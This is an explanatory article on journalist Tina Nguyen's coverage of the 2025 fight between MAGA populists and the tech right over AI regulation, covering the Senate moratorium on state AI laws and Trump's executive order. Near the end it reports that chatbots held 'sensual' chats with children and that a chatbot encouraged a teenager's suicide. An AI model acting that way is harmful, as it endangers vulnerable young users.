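# Tina Nguyen's reporting on the split between MAGA populists and the tech right over AI

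## Tina Nguyen and the two camps in Trump's coalition

Tina Nguyen is an American journalist who covers Washington for The Verge, a technology news site. Since 2025, much of her reporting has covered a dispute over artificial intelligence within Donald Trump's coalition. Populists in his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement want the government to restrain the AI industry. The technology investors and executives who backed him in 2024 want the industry to grow with few legal limits, and above all want to avoid fifty different sets of state rules. Both groups have had influence with the president. Because Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2024, the dispute has strongly affected whether the United States regulates AI and who regulates it.

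### A reporter from inside the movement

Nguyen learned about the American right as part of the movement. She discussed her early career in *Q&A*, a Columbia Journalism Review interview by Cameron Joseph (2024), who disclosed that they are friends. She attended Claremont McKenna, a small California college that has produced many conservatives, and began her career at right-wing publications, including the Daily Caller, where her boss was Tucker Carlson, later a Fox News host. The Daily Caller fired her, but Carlson recommended her for her next job. She left the movement in 2013, before Trump's rise.

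She then wrote for Vanity Fair, covered the first Trump White House for Politico and became a founding partner of the news company Puck, according to her staff biography, The Verge's *Tina Nguyen*. Her book about her years on the right, *The MAGA Diaries*, came out in January 2024. Roush (2025), in *The Verge hires Nguyen as a senior reporter*, reported that she started at The Verge in late February 2025 and quoted its editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, calling her "deeply sourced in the world of MAGA politics." That summer she started a weekly newsletter, Regulator. Nguyen (2025), in *TikTok, #freedom edition*, described its subject as the collision between Big Tech and Big Government.

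Patel's phrase is fair, and Nguyen's work is useful mostly because of her sources. Populist organisers take her calls, as do White House insiders and the lobbyists on the other side, some of whom text her while a vote is still under way. She told Joseph that she owes her career to people she now reports on and sometimes feels she is betraying them, but that she is not their advocate: "I am simply telling you what's happening."

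The people best placed to tell Nguyen what happened often gain from telling it. Her fullest account of a populist victory, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (July 2025), explains why the Senate threw out a ban on state AI laws. It relies largely on Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, who claimed the credit, and on unnamed lobbyists and staffers. Nguyen acknowledged that the pair might seem "too self-congratulatory" and asked Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, to confirm their account. Van Beek told her that events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described them on Bannon's show, then sent her a link to an episode. This is weaker corroboration than it looks. After publication, a spokesperson for Senator Marsha Blackburn disputed that Bannon had talked the senator out of a compromise, and The Verge added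 the denial. Nguyen's articles are good evidence of what the populists did and what they wanted people to believe about it, but weaker evidence on whether their pressure decided the outcome.

Nguyen began at The Verge with a thesis that she restated at the end of the year in *How Silicon Valley turned Trump into a fellow broligarch* (2025): "Technology is transforming human behavior, and human behavior shapes politics." That thesis is too broad for almost any event to disprove, but she also made a prediction that could be tested. Populist anger, much of it aimed at Big Tech, had carried Trump back into office, and she expected him to act for the people who felt it. By December she had concluded that he was helping the billionaires instead. Her editors had announced that she would cover "the tech industry's embrace of the MAGA movement," but she went in looking for conflict between the two.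 In 2025 there was plenty of both cooperation and conflict.

### Who belongs to which camp

The MAGA populists are Trump supporters who put workers, families, religion and national sovereignty ahead of business interests, and who distrust large technology companies. Bannon, the best known, was Trump's chief strategist in the first term and now hosts War Room, a daily political show that urges its audience to contact members of Congress. Davis, a lawyer, runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, and has advised Trump on antitrust. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, attacked Big Tech long before AI became the issue. Joe Allen, a writer, became War Room's editor for transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to enhance human beings directly, and he treats AI as part of that project.

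The tech right consists of technology investors, founders and executives who back Trump and want AI developed quickly with few legal limits. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, joined the White House in 2025 as its "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He kept 708 technology investments while he advised on policy, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in AlterNet's *'Tech bros out of control'*. The camp also includes Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* quotes Bannon dismissing Musk, Andreessen and their circle as "completely atheistic, 11-year-old boys."

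The two camps overlap on some issues. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* reported that Bannon and Hawley both spoke at a summit in Washington on April 2, 2025, held by the startup investor Y Combinator. The summit's theme was small technology companies against giants such as Google, Apple and Meta. Populists who want to break up Google can find allies in Silicon Valley as long as the discussion is limited to monopoly.

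Vice President JD Vance has ties to both camps. He is a protégé of the technology investor Peter Thiel, and he has also used populist rhetoric at NatCon, the National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting of the nationalist and religious right. In *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (September 2025), Nguyen described him as trying to serve as a bridge. That position is a political risk for Vance, who may run for president. In a December article excerpted in AlterNet's *'MAGA hates' key Trump alliance*, Nguyen argued that backing a ban on state AI laws would be "disastrous" for any candidate who depended on the MAGA base, and named Vance.

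### The alliance of 2024

The simplest reason the camps came together was money. Musk endorsed Trump soon after the July 2024 assassination attempt in Butler, Pennsylvania, and went on to spend a quarter of a billion dollars on Trump and other Republicans, according to NPR's reporting on GBH (2025). Bannon acknowledged that the money was welcome, telling Semafor's *‘He’s gotta go’* (2025) that Musk had written the cheque "when we had no money."

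The two camps also shared an opposition to "wokeism." In January 2024, Nguyen had told Joseph that for many on the right the coming election was "really about the fight against wokeism," by which she meant efforts by universities, companies and other elite institutions to create equity at what many Americans saw as the expense of merit. In September 2025, she wrote that the two camps "had united briefly to get an anti-woke Trump into the White House." They could leave the question of what to do about AI until after the election.

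Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and spoke at NatCon in 2025, traced the right's hostility to an older grievance. He told Nguyen that conservatives felt the tech industry as a whole "was colluding against conservatives to silence conservative ideas," and he thought that feeling had been accurate for a long time. The offences he listed included algorithms that buried conservative posts, bans from Twitter, lost advertising income, "misinformation" labels and Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

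Ball is an AI optimist, not a populist, and has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His agreement with the complaint so carries more weight than Bannon's would, but it is still an opinion, and Nguyen did not test it in the article. The platforms did remove posts about covid that they judged false or dangerous, but the claim that they colluded against conservatives goes much further.

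Whether or not the grievance was true, it influenced government policy. Type Investigations' *How Ideas of a Vast Censorship Network Moved From the Online Fringe* (2026) reports that officials closed R/FIMI, a State Department office that dealt with foreign disinformation, and cut its jobs. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then announced the end of "government-sponsored censorship" in an interview with Mike Benz, a right-wing internet activist who also appeared at NatCon.

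The same grievance helps explain why conservatives could see Musk, a technology billionaire, as an ally. He had bought Twitter in 2022 and let banned conservatives back on. Ball told Nguyen that social conservatives who used a chatbot at all would choose xAI's Grok, "because they trusted Grok." They trusted Musk personally, and that trust extended little to the rest of the industry. Nguyen found that after the election, conservatives mostly stopped thinking of technology companies as active censors but still distrusted them for other reasons.

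### The Copyright Office

In May 2025 the camps clashed over the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. AI companies train their models on enormous quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. They argue that this is fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The office had been preparing a report on the question.

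On May 8, Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden (Michigan Public, 2025). The Copyright Office then released an early version of its report on AI training. The office concluded that some commercial training on "vast troves of copyrighted works" went beyond fair use, especially where companies had obtained the works illegally and the output competed with them. The finding does not bind any court, and the office added that government intervention "would be premature at this time." A day after the release, the administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter.

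Two men arrived at the Library on May 12 with letters appointing them to leadership posts. In *Elon Musk's apparent power play at the Copyright Office completely backfired*, Nguyen reported that neither came from DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's cost-cutting operation, although many people assumed they did. Paul Perkins was a Justice Department veteran who had prosecuted fraud, and Brian Nieves had worked on investigations of Big Tech for the House Judiciary Committee. Their new superior as acting Librarian was Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, whose department was then fighting Google in court. According to Nguyen, populist lawmakers, lawyers and conservative media companies had lobbied all weekend to get people like these. Davis had complained on Truth Social, Trump's social network, that "tech bros" would now steal creators' copyrights, and Trump reposted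 the complaint even though it was about his own decision.

Nguyen's identification of the appointees is well supported, and it corrected a mistake. Her account of why the firings happened is less well supported. She wrote that her sources were "convinced" Musk and Sacks had engineered them. Davis was the only person on the populist side whom she quoted by name. The lobbyist who said Blanche was "there to stick it to tech" was anonymous, and Musk and xAI did not answer her. Coverage such as PetaPixel's *Democrats and Republicans Unwilling to Hand Copyright Office to Big Tech* (2025) relayed her findings without checking them independently. *Questions But Not Chaos at the Copyright Office*, from the copyright blog The Illusion of More, says the one-day gap between report and dismissal supports the theory that technology interests were at work, but that this remains speculation. One could also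 read the appointments as a White House putting its own loyalists into an agency that belongs to Congress, with no particular faction behind it.

Nguyen's wording became more certain over the year. In May she described an "apparent" power play. By December she wrote of the tech industry that "They've tried taking over the Library of Congress," without offering new evidence there for dropping the qualifier.

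The populists' men did not take charge that day either. Library staff called the Capitol Police, and both appointees left voluntarily, according to Perlmutter's lawsuit, as summarised in Publishers Weekly's *Fired Copyright Chief Sues in Federal Court to Get Job Back* (2025). The populists had shown that they could get Trump to listen when they objected to a favour for the AI industry, but they had not won control of the office.

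### Musk's departure

Musk left the White House at the end of that month. At a farewell on May 30, Trump called him a friend who had "done a fantastic job" (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With White House Senior Adviser Elon R. Musk*, 2025). Six days later, the two men were attacking each other on the social networks they own.

Nguyen's July article attributed the falling-out to populists inside the White House, who shared Bannon's ideology and had convinced Trump that Musk's people were disloyal. Axios' *The White House adviser who fueled the Trump-Musk NASA feud* (2025) describes a mechanism. Musk had persuaded Trump to nominate Jared Isaacman, a billionaire who had flown in space and given money to Democrats, to lead NASA. Sergio Gor, the White House personnel director, kept bringing up the donations and left a file about them in the Oval Office on the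 day of Musk's farewell. Trump raised the donations with Musk, who barely defended his candidate, and the nomination was over within a day or so. Trump had known about the donations for months. Gor told others that senators were to blame, but Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee in charge, denied it.

This supports Nguyen on the charge of disloyalty but not on ideology. Axios' sources, most of them also unnamed, describe a personal grudge in which Gor resented Musk's interference in appointments and disliked being called out in front of the Cabinet. According to RTÉ (2025), the White House instead said Musk was unhappy with Trump's tax and spending bill "because it does not include the policies he wanted." The populists had been fighting him since December 2024 over a different issue, H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. Musk defended the visas, while Bannon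 called them a scam.

These accounts barely mention AI, so the break is poor evidence of a dispute over AI policy. The tech right lost Musk, its most powerful man in the White House, and Bannon celebrated, but Sacks, who shaped AI policy, stayed. Bannon wanted the purge to reach Musk's allies too, but Semafor's *Musk’s administration allies become targets* judged that he was unlikely to get his way.

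Ball told Nguyen that Musk lost social conservatives when xAI released sexualised chatbot characters. Nguyen wrote that the right had "permanently exiled" him, which was too strong even for 2025. Vance had made calls to end the feud after Musk announced a third party, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Vance brokered a truce between Trump and Musk* (2025). On November 4, Trump nominated Isaacman again, according to the Wikipedia article *Trump–Musk feud*.

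### Preemption and the moratorium

From the summer of 2025, the two camps argued more specifically about whether states should be able to pass their own AI laws. Preemption is the rule that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can decide how much state law to override, and Nguyen explained the choice in July by comparing it with the minimum wage. The federal minimum of $7.25 an hour is a floor. States may require more, and California requires more than twice as much. An AI law of that kind would give every American some protection and let states add to it. Under full preemption, the federal rule would also be the ceiling, as if Congress had barred California from requiring more than $7.25.

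A moratorium is a proposed multi-year ban on states making or enforcing their own AI laws. It need not come with a federal standard. The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a ten-year version in 2024, and Cruz took it up. They argued that Congress needs time to write one good national law, and that companies should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures while they wait. Nguyen disagreed, writing that even five years was a very long "extension on Congress' homework" and that companies had survived the patchwork of state privacy laws, though they found it inconvenient.

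People who want strict rules for AI could accept preemption if the federal law were as tough as the toughest state law. Consumer groups take roughly that position on privacy. A moratorium offers no such trade, because state protections would stop at once and nobody could say what Congress would replace them with.

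## The attempts to ban state AI laws, June to December 2025

A ten-year ban on state AI laws came close to passing as part of Trump's 940-page tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, added the ban, and the House passed the bill in May. Few members seem to have noticed the ban. Guthrie later conceded to this, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals: "We didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've."

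Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, was one of the members who had missed the ban. On June 3, about two weeks after voting for the bill, she wrote on X that she had not known about it and threatened to vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the ban still in it. Nguyen pointed out that, with such a thin Republican majority, losing Greene could have endangered the whole bill. Nguyen dates the MAGA media's interest in the ban to this episode.

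Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority instead of the usual sixty votes, but every provision has to bear directly on the budget, which a plain ban on state laws does not. The Texas Tribune (2025) described how Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, got around this by creating a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure that states could draw on only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted his version.

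The ban gained new opponents because of the broadband money involved. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole endangered the whole $42 billion Congress had set aside for broadband, much of it for rural areas. Cruz's committee insisted that the programme was optional and covered only the new fund. Bannon sided with Cantwell on this, telling Nguyen that red states would have to choose between protecting their citizens from AI and getting them online.

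### The case for the ban and the populists' reply

Supporters of the ban talked most about the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. The American Innovators Network, a lobby for startups, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that compliance "on a paper-thin budget has become a complete barrier to entry for startups." Supporters also talked about China. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, which Meta backs, told the Tribune, "A fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." Supporters also argued for taking more time over regulation. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast."

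Cruz made a more partisan argument, that the states rushing to regulate AI were Democratic. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Colorado's law, which is meant to stop AI systems from discriminating, "turns AI into the left's DEI police."

This last argument was awkward because Republican states were writing AI laws too. Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a sweeping one in Texas. Angela Paxton, a Republican Texas state senator, objected that the ban would stop the state from enforcing protections for children against AI-generated pornography. Tennessee had the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against imitations of their voices.

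In AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, responded to concerns about the cost of a patchwork of state laws by saying that many industries already deal with different state and local rules. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, responded to the argument about China by saying that everyone in the movement wanted to beat China, but "I just think we have different prescriptions for doing so."

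Davis and Bannon called the ban an "AI amnesty" for the largest technology companies. Bannon told Nguyen that he was not against AI, only against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people." He meant Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sacks, who did not run an AI laboratory but had influence with the president.

The request for more time was the weakest part of the supporters' case. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, thought a short moratorium would force Congress to act, according to IAPP, but the provision did not require it to. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had spent years trying to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, did not expect Congress to act. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, according to IAPP. The concern about startups is more serious, although the endorsements Cruz's committee collected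 gave no figure for the cost.

### The last day

By June 27, the Tribune had identified four Republican senators who firmly opposed the ban: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If all 47 Democrats voted with them, they would have exactly the 51 votes needed to strike it.

Cruz then won Blackburn over with a deal on Sunday, June 29, to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's safety online and on people's rights to their own name, voice and likeness, which are important to Nashville's musicians. She agreed partly because she thought it would help her children's safety bill get through Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

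Nguyen reports that Davis called Bannon at eight the next morning, a Monday, and asked for the first hour of War Room. Bannon had assumed that if Blackburn could accept the deal, so could he. Davis told him it was "actually worse than the original." They and their guests attacked the ban on air for hours, and Davis later told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times.

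Bannon also called Blackburn. By his account, he promised her his audience's support and said, "don't think you have to compromise." At 2 p.m., a worried lobbyist texted Nguyen that Blackburn seemed about to propose deleting the ban. Around 6 p.m., Bannon announced on his show that she had changed sides, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she had not. Blackburn confirmed the change at 8 p.m. An hour later, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the ban, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, soon signed on.

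The industry's last hope was Trump, who had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend. Davis was urging Trump's staff to keep him out of it. Lobbyists heard that a statement would come at one in the morning, but none came. At about four, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, with Cruz in the majority. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

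### What changed Blackburn's mind

Nguyen attributed the result "entirely" to Bannon and Davis, citing Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists. Some of these people were on the losing side and had no reason to flatter Bannon, which makes their account more credible, but lobbyists who have just lost may also prefer to blame a talk show rather than a badly drafted clause. The Future of Life Institute's endorsement of the pair's version adds little. The best evidence for Nguyen's account is Bannon's six o'clock announcement, which shows that he knew Blackburn's decision two hours before she made it public and was plainly in touch with her. This does not prove that he persuaded her, and her office says he did not.

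Another explanation starts ten hours before Davis picked up the phone. At 9:55 on Sunday night, the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, published a legal analysis of the compromise, *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). The new text exempted laws on child safety and likeness only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. But a law such as the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely lose their protection. The condition also applied to general laws that the earlier draft had exempted outright, so Davis's "worse than the original" was a fair legal point as well as a slogan.

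Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, read the clause differently. In the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, he predicted that states would exploit the exemption to regulate AI under other names, but this evidently did not reassure Blackburn.

Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. IAPP said a letter from 130 organisations making the same point appeared to have prompted the reversal, and that Blackburn walked away when Cruz would not remove the wording. Chow's (2025) TIME profile, *Marsha Blackburn*, credited loud criticism from campaigners for children's online safety. Axios (2025) described a "flood of opposition" from governors, unions, religious groups and more than a hundred consumer and children's organisations. A second Axios (2025) article, published two days later, said Blackburn was motivated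 mainly by Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's safety. It mentioned Bannon and Davis chiefly as people who had weakened Cruz.

Much of this opposition was in place before the weekend. Nguyen reported that 17 governors and 37 state attorneys general had written to Senate leaders against the ban, while the legal blog Inside Privacy counted 40 attorneys general. By comparison, the 9,000 contacts Davis reported look modest, at an average of 90 per senator.

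Nguyen also read too much into the final tally when she called the 52 Republican votes against the ban "a blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital." By then the amendment had the votes to pass, and a Republican who stood by the moratorium would have gained nothing and drawn an attack from Bannon. Transformer says Cruz himself voted as he did because he saw that the amendment was going to pass.

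By Nguyen's count, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul would bring the Senate to a 50–50 tie on the ban, and Collins would give its opponents a majority. Nguyen left out Johnson, whom the Tribune had listed among the most ardent opponents. If he still opposed the ban, its opponents could have won without Blackburn, provided Collins still joined them, which nobody can know.

Davis's claim to have kept Trump quiet is even harder to check, and nobody else has confirmed it. He told AP that he had texted the president and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, suggested that the administration may have been willing to drop the ban to get the rest of the bill through by July 4. That would explain Trump's silence even if Davis had not influenced him.

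The lawyers and the children's groups probably gave Blackburn her reason to leave the deal, and Bannon's audience likely made it safer for a Trump loyalist to do so. Transformer divided the credit in roughly the same way. It also pointed out that Blackburn had been content with a ban that exempted laws protecting children and musicians, which Nguyen's story of two warring camps tends to obscure. A moratorium confined to laws on the extreme risks of AI might well have passed.

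### The leaked order

Guthrie and Cruz said they would try again. In November, supporters of a ban tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, and this time Trump spoke up. On November 18 he posted that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine," meaning investment in AI (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, Tech Policy Press). The next day, a six-page draft of an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, was circulating in Washington.

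In *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, Nguyen reports that the draft relied on four agencies. The Justice Department would have thirty days to set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department would identify which states could lose broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, would target state rules on ideological bias in AI, and the Federal Communications Commission would develop a national reporting standard for AI companies.

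Nguyen's sources were just as interested in the agencies that the draft did not mention. These included the National Institute of Standards and Technology (which works on how to measure and manage AI risks), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's cybersecurity agency, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The first two belong to the Commerce Department, so they might have contributed to its work without being named. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, acknowledged that Sacks might consult these agencies in practice but found it "surprising to not list them out."

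Sacks, by contrast, appeared throughout the draft order. Nguyen wrote that every official carrying it out would have to consult him. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported, based on a summary of the draft, that he would have a part in "the majority" of the agencies' work. That is a slightly smaller role than Nguyen described, but still a large one for a part-time adviser with investments in the industry. An adviser close to the White House told Nguyen that "power grab" was too strong a term and settled on "consolidation."

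Nguyen judged the draft order "legally unenforceable" outside the White House. That goes too far, since a president can instruct the Justice Department to sue, though he cannot guarantee that it will win. Charlie Bullock, co-author of the June analysis, told her how the order might work anyway. A state that lost its federal grants could sue and perhaps get them back, but the case would take a long time, and legislators who foresaw this might decide not to pass an AI law.

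Trump had been due to sign the draft order on Friday, November 21. Bannon gave part of that day's show to the draft, Democrats protested in public, and sceptical Republicans prepared statements. Trump did not sign it, and the following week he instead issued an uncontroversial order about AI research at the national laboratories. The rest of Nguyen's headline, "and it blew up in his face," was accurate for about three weeks, until Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

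### The order of December 11

The defence bill went ahead without a ban, and rumours of an order started again. On December 5, Nguyen's *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* described Bannon's circle trying to repeat the summer's campaign. Joe Allen warned on Bannon's show that by signing the order, Trump would "incur the outrage of everyone who believed in him to defend legacy Americans" against both immigrants and technology companies. "Legacy Americans" is a hard-right term for people whose families have been in the country for generations. Nguyen noted that the argument had become more openly far-right since July.

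Even people who favoured preemption were privately trying to stop or soften the order. Two of Nguyen's sources thought Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had the best chance of talking Trump out of it. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI safeguards, told her that the industry itself was divided. He said experienced lobbyists at companies such as Google and Microsoft knew what was politically possible, while Sacks and Marc Andreessen refused to compromise. Calidas opposes the ban, so he is not a neutral source on its supporters. Nguyen did not expect the efforts to stop the order to succeed outright, and wrote that it was "inevitable" that Trump would sign something.

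He signed on December 11. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* wrote that he and Sacks had "quietly scaled back" the order, but the design was much the same. The summary by Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, has the same four agencies doing broadly similar jobs:

| | Leaked draft, as Nguyen described it | Signed order, as Arroyo summarised it |
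|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Justice Department task force | Justice Department task force |
| Money | Any federal funding, from highways to education | Broadband funds, plus a review of discretionary grants |
| National reporting standard | Communications commission develops one | Commission and Sacks consider whether to adopt one |
| White House advisers | Sacks throughout; science office absent | Sacks in several sections, the science adviser in some |
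| Child safety | No exception mentioned | Exempt from the proposed federal law |

Some of these differences may be smaller than they look. Axios had described the draft as putting conditions on federal grants, which is close to what Trump signed. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, was also not much of a check on Sacks, since both men had supported the July moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

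The order asks Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchasing of AI. According to Arroyo's summary, the exception for child safety applies only to this proposal, not to the lawsuits or the grants.

An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the order left every state AI law in place. To block a state law, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with existing federal rules, interferes unconstitutionally with trade between states or is unlawful in some other way. Only Congress can override state laws as a class, and it had turned down the idea twice in six months.

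The populists in Congress hardly objected. The Center Square's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* reported that by the afternoon after the signing, no Republican member known for caution about AI had condemned the order. Blackburn, by then running for governor of Tennessee, wrote that "President Trump is right" about the need for federal standards. Only a day had passed, and some members may have been waiting to read the text. But their silence also fits how the situation had changed since July, when senators had to cast a vote, Bannon's audience could threaten them, and Trump had taken no public position. In December there was no vote, and objecting would have meant opposing Trump.

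A few days later, The Verge published the year-end column in which Nguyen gave up her expectation that Trump would side with the populists. She called the industry's spending a normal way to play politics, and was struck more by its attempt to get rid of any law that might restrain it "without suggesting any federal law to replace them." That criticism was fair to the July moratorium but is less fair to the December order, which at least asks for a federal proposal, though the job of drafting it went to two men who had wanted state laws blocked first.

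On a New York radio programme the week before, a listener had asked Nguyen whether Congress was working on any law about "digital twins," AI models that imitate people and do the work of human staff. She could think of none. The closest example she had was Colorado's law against bias, which Cruz had attacked in the summer.

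## What the populists hold against the AI industry

Two months after the Senate threw out the moratorium, the populists laid out their objections to the AI industry at the fifth NatCon, in Washington in the first week of September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff, according to *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025), a speaker's post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Nguyen found nearly half the panels were explicitly about technology. Earlier NatCons had covered technology too, but mostly censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025).

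Nguyen opened her report with a scene in a breakout room on the first day. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, had just argued that tech founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, told him that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism." Miller said its people were secular globalists who wanted mass unemployment and saw humanity as a "bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer) for artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. Sankar calmly agreed that Silicon Valley had filled a "God-shaped hole" with its belief in human-level AI, but said that AI "doesn't imply a transhumanist future."

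Nguyen wrote that Miller had called earlier that day for "a literal holy war" on AI developers. The word "literal" goes too far, because the speech he posted calls developers traitors and apostates but proposes regulation, treaties and a campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone trying to build superintelligence. Miller was also not a typical populist. It was his first NatCon, he had followed AI for 35 years, and he advises a startup that uses AI for matchmaking. In the LessWrong discussion *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, one objection was that he belonged to the AI safety community and so could not represent MAGA.

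Nguyen wrote that by the end of the conference, no one seemed to agree with Sankar. Fred Bauer, who covered it for UnHerd (2025), saw more of a contest between people who want technology to rebuild American industry and people who fear what it does to human dignity. Nguyen acknowledged that the hostility varied a great deal. This was partly because the speakers objected to different things.

### Jobs and state payments

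The most widely shared objection is that AI will take jobs. Senator Josh Hawley told the conference that AI would put millions of Americans out of work, and cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, according to his office's *ICYMI* (2025). Bannon worries most about people in their twenties, when they are starting a profession. He told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that AI was already blocking them from administrative, managerial and junior technical jobs. Chronicles' *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension* (2025) cites data from the research firm Revelio Labs showing that entry-level job postings have fallen about 35 percent since January 2023. The article says AI played a significant role in that fall, but the figure alone cannot show how large that role was.

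Miller went further, arguing that an AI that can do anything a person can do would also learn new jobs faster than people could retrain for them. This was his answer to economists' usual reply that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them. Everyone would then live on state payments funded by taxes on AI companies. He put the cost at $20 trillion a year and asked how long the companies would go on paying. He would object even to generous payments, because husbands would no longer be breadwinners and every child would become, economically, "a ward of the state." His conclusion follows only if companies build human-level AI as he defines it, meaning machines that can do both physical and mental work at a competitive price.

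In an opinion piece for Fox News, Sankar called the story of job losses "a ploy to attract investors," gain media attention and consolidate political power. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and critic of the industry, partly agrees. He told Salon that many of the AI companies' warnings are in effect marketing. Hawley's argument does rely on the word of executives he otherwise distrusts. But Sankar sells AI too, and his evidence is thin. He describes manufacturers who used AI to open a third shift and a nurse who gained time at the bedside, and says AI can make a worker fifty times more productive. Unless demand grows to match, an employer would need fewer such workers. Sankar wants workers to share the gains through pay and equity, but he proposes no rule that would require employers to share them.

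By December the jobs argument had also taken a nativist form. Nguyen reported that Joe Allen, speaking up for "legacy Americans" on War Room, called technology companies "probably a greater threat to their jobs and to their rights" than immigrants. Miller had made a similar comparison at NatCon, saying that conservatives who wanted borders against foreigners should also protect the country's "digital borders" against AIs, which he said would never assimilate but "will take our jobs."

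AI's economic effects don't depend on ancestry, since software that replaces accountants will replace those who arrived last year as readily as those whose families came in 1700. Nativism can also lead to support for automation. *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia*, a column in The American Conservative, proposes having robots pick fruit and AI do the coding now assigned to H-1B visa holders, so that employers have less reason to bring in foreign workers. On that view, Hawley's limits on automation would help businesses that want cheap migrant labour.

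### Children, and what happened to Grok

Hawley made a more concrete case about children. He told NatCon that Meta's internal documents had permitted its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, and that ChatGPT had encouraged a troubled teenager to kill himself. He asked for enforceable technical standards and serious thought about age checks for chatbots. Several families have also sued the chatbot company Character.AI, saying it contributed to their teenagers' suicides. Mitchell pointed out that Marc Andreessen was a major backer of the company. His backing gives the populists a direct link between this harm and the tech right.

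The day after the conference, Dean Ball told Nguyen that people could talk reasonably about how to make chatbots safer for children, but not fruitfully if the real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists." This is a fair warning about Miller, who wants to shame the developers of superintelligence out of their work. It fits Hawley less well, because he proposed safety standards in the same speech in which he attacked the industry's beliefs. Bauer found fairly broad agreement at a panel on AI and the family, where the suggestions included phone-free schools, age verification for pornography and limits on AI "companions" for minors.

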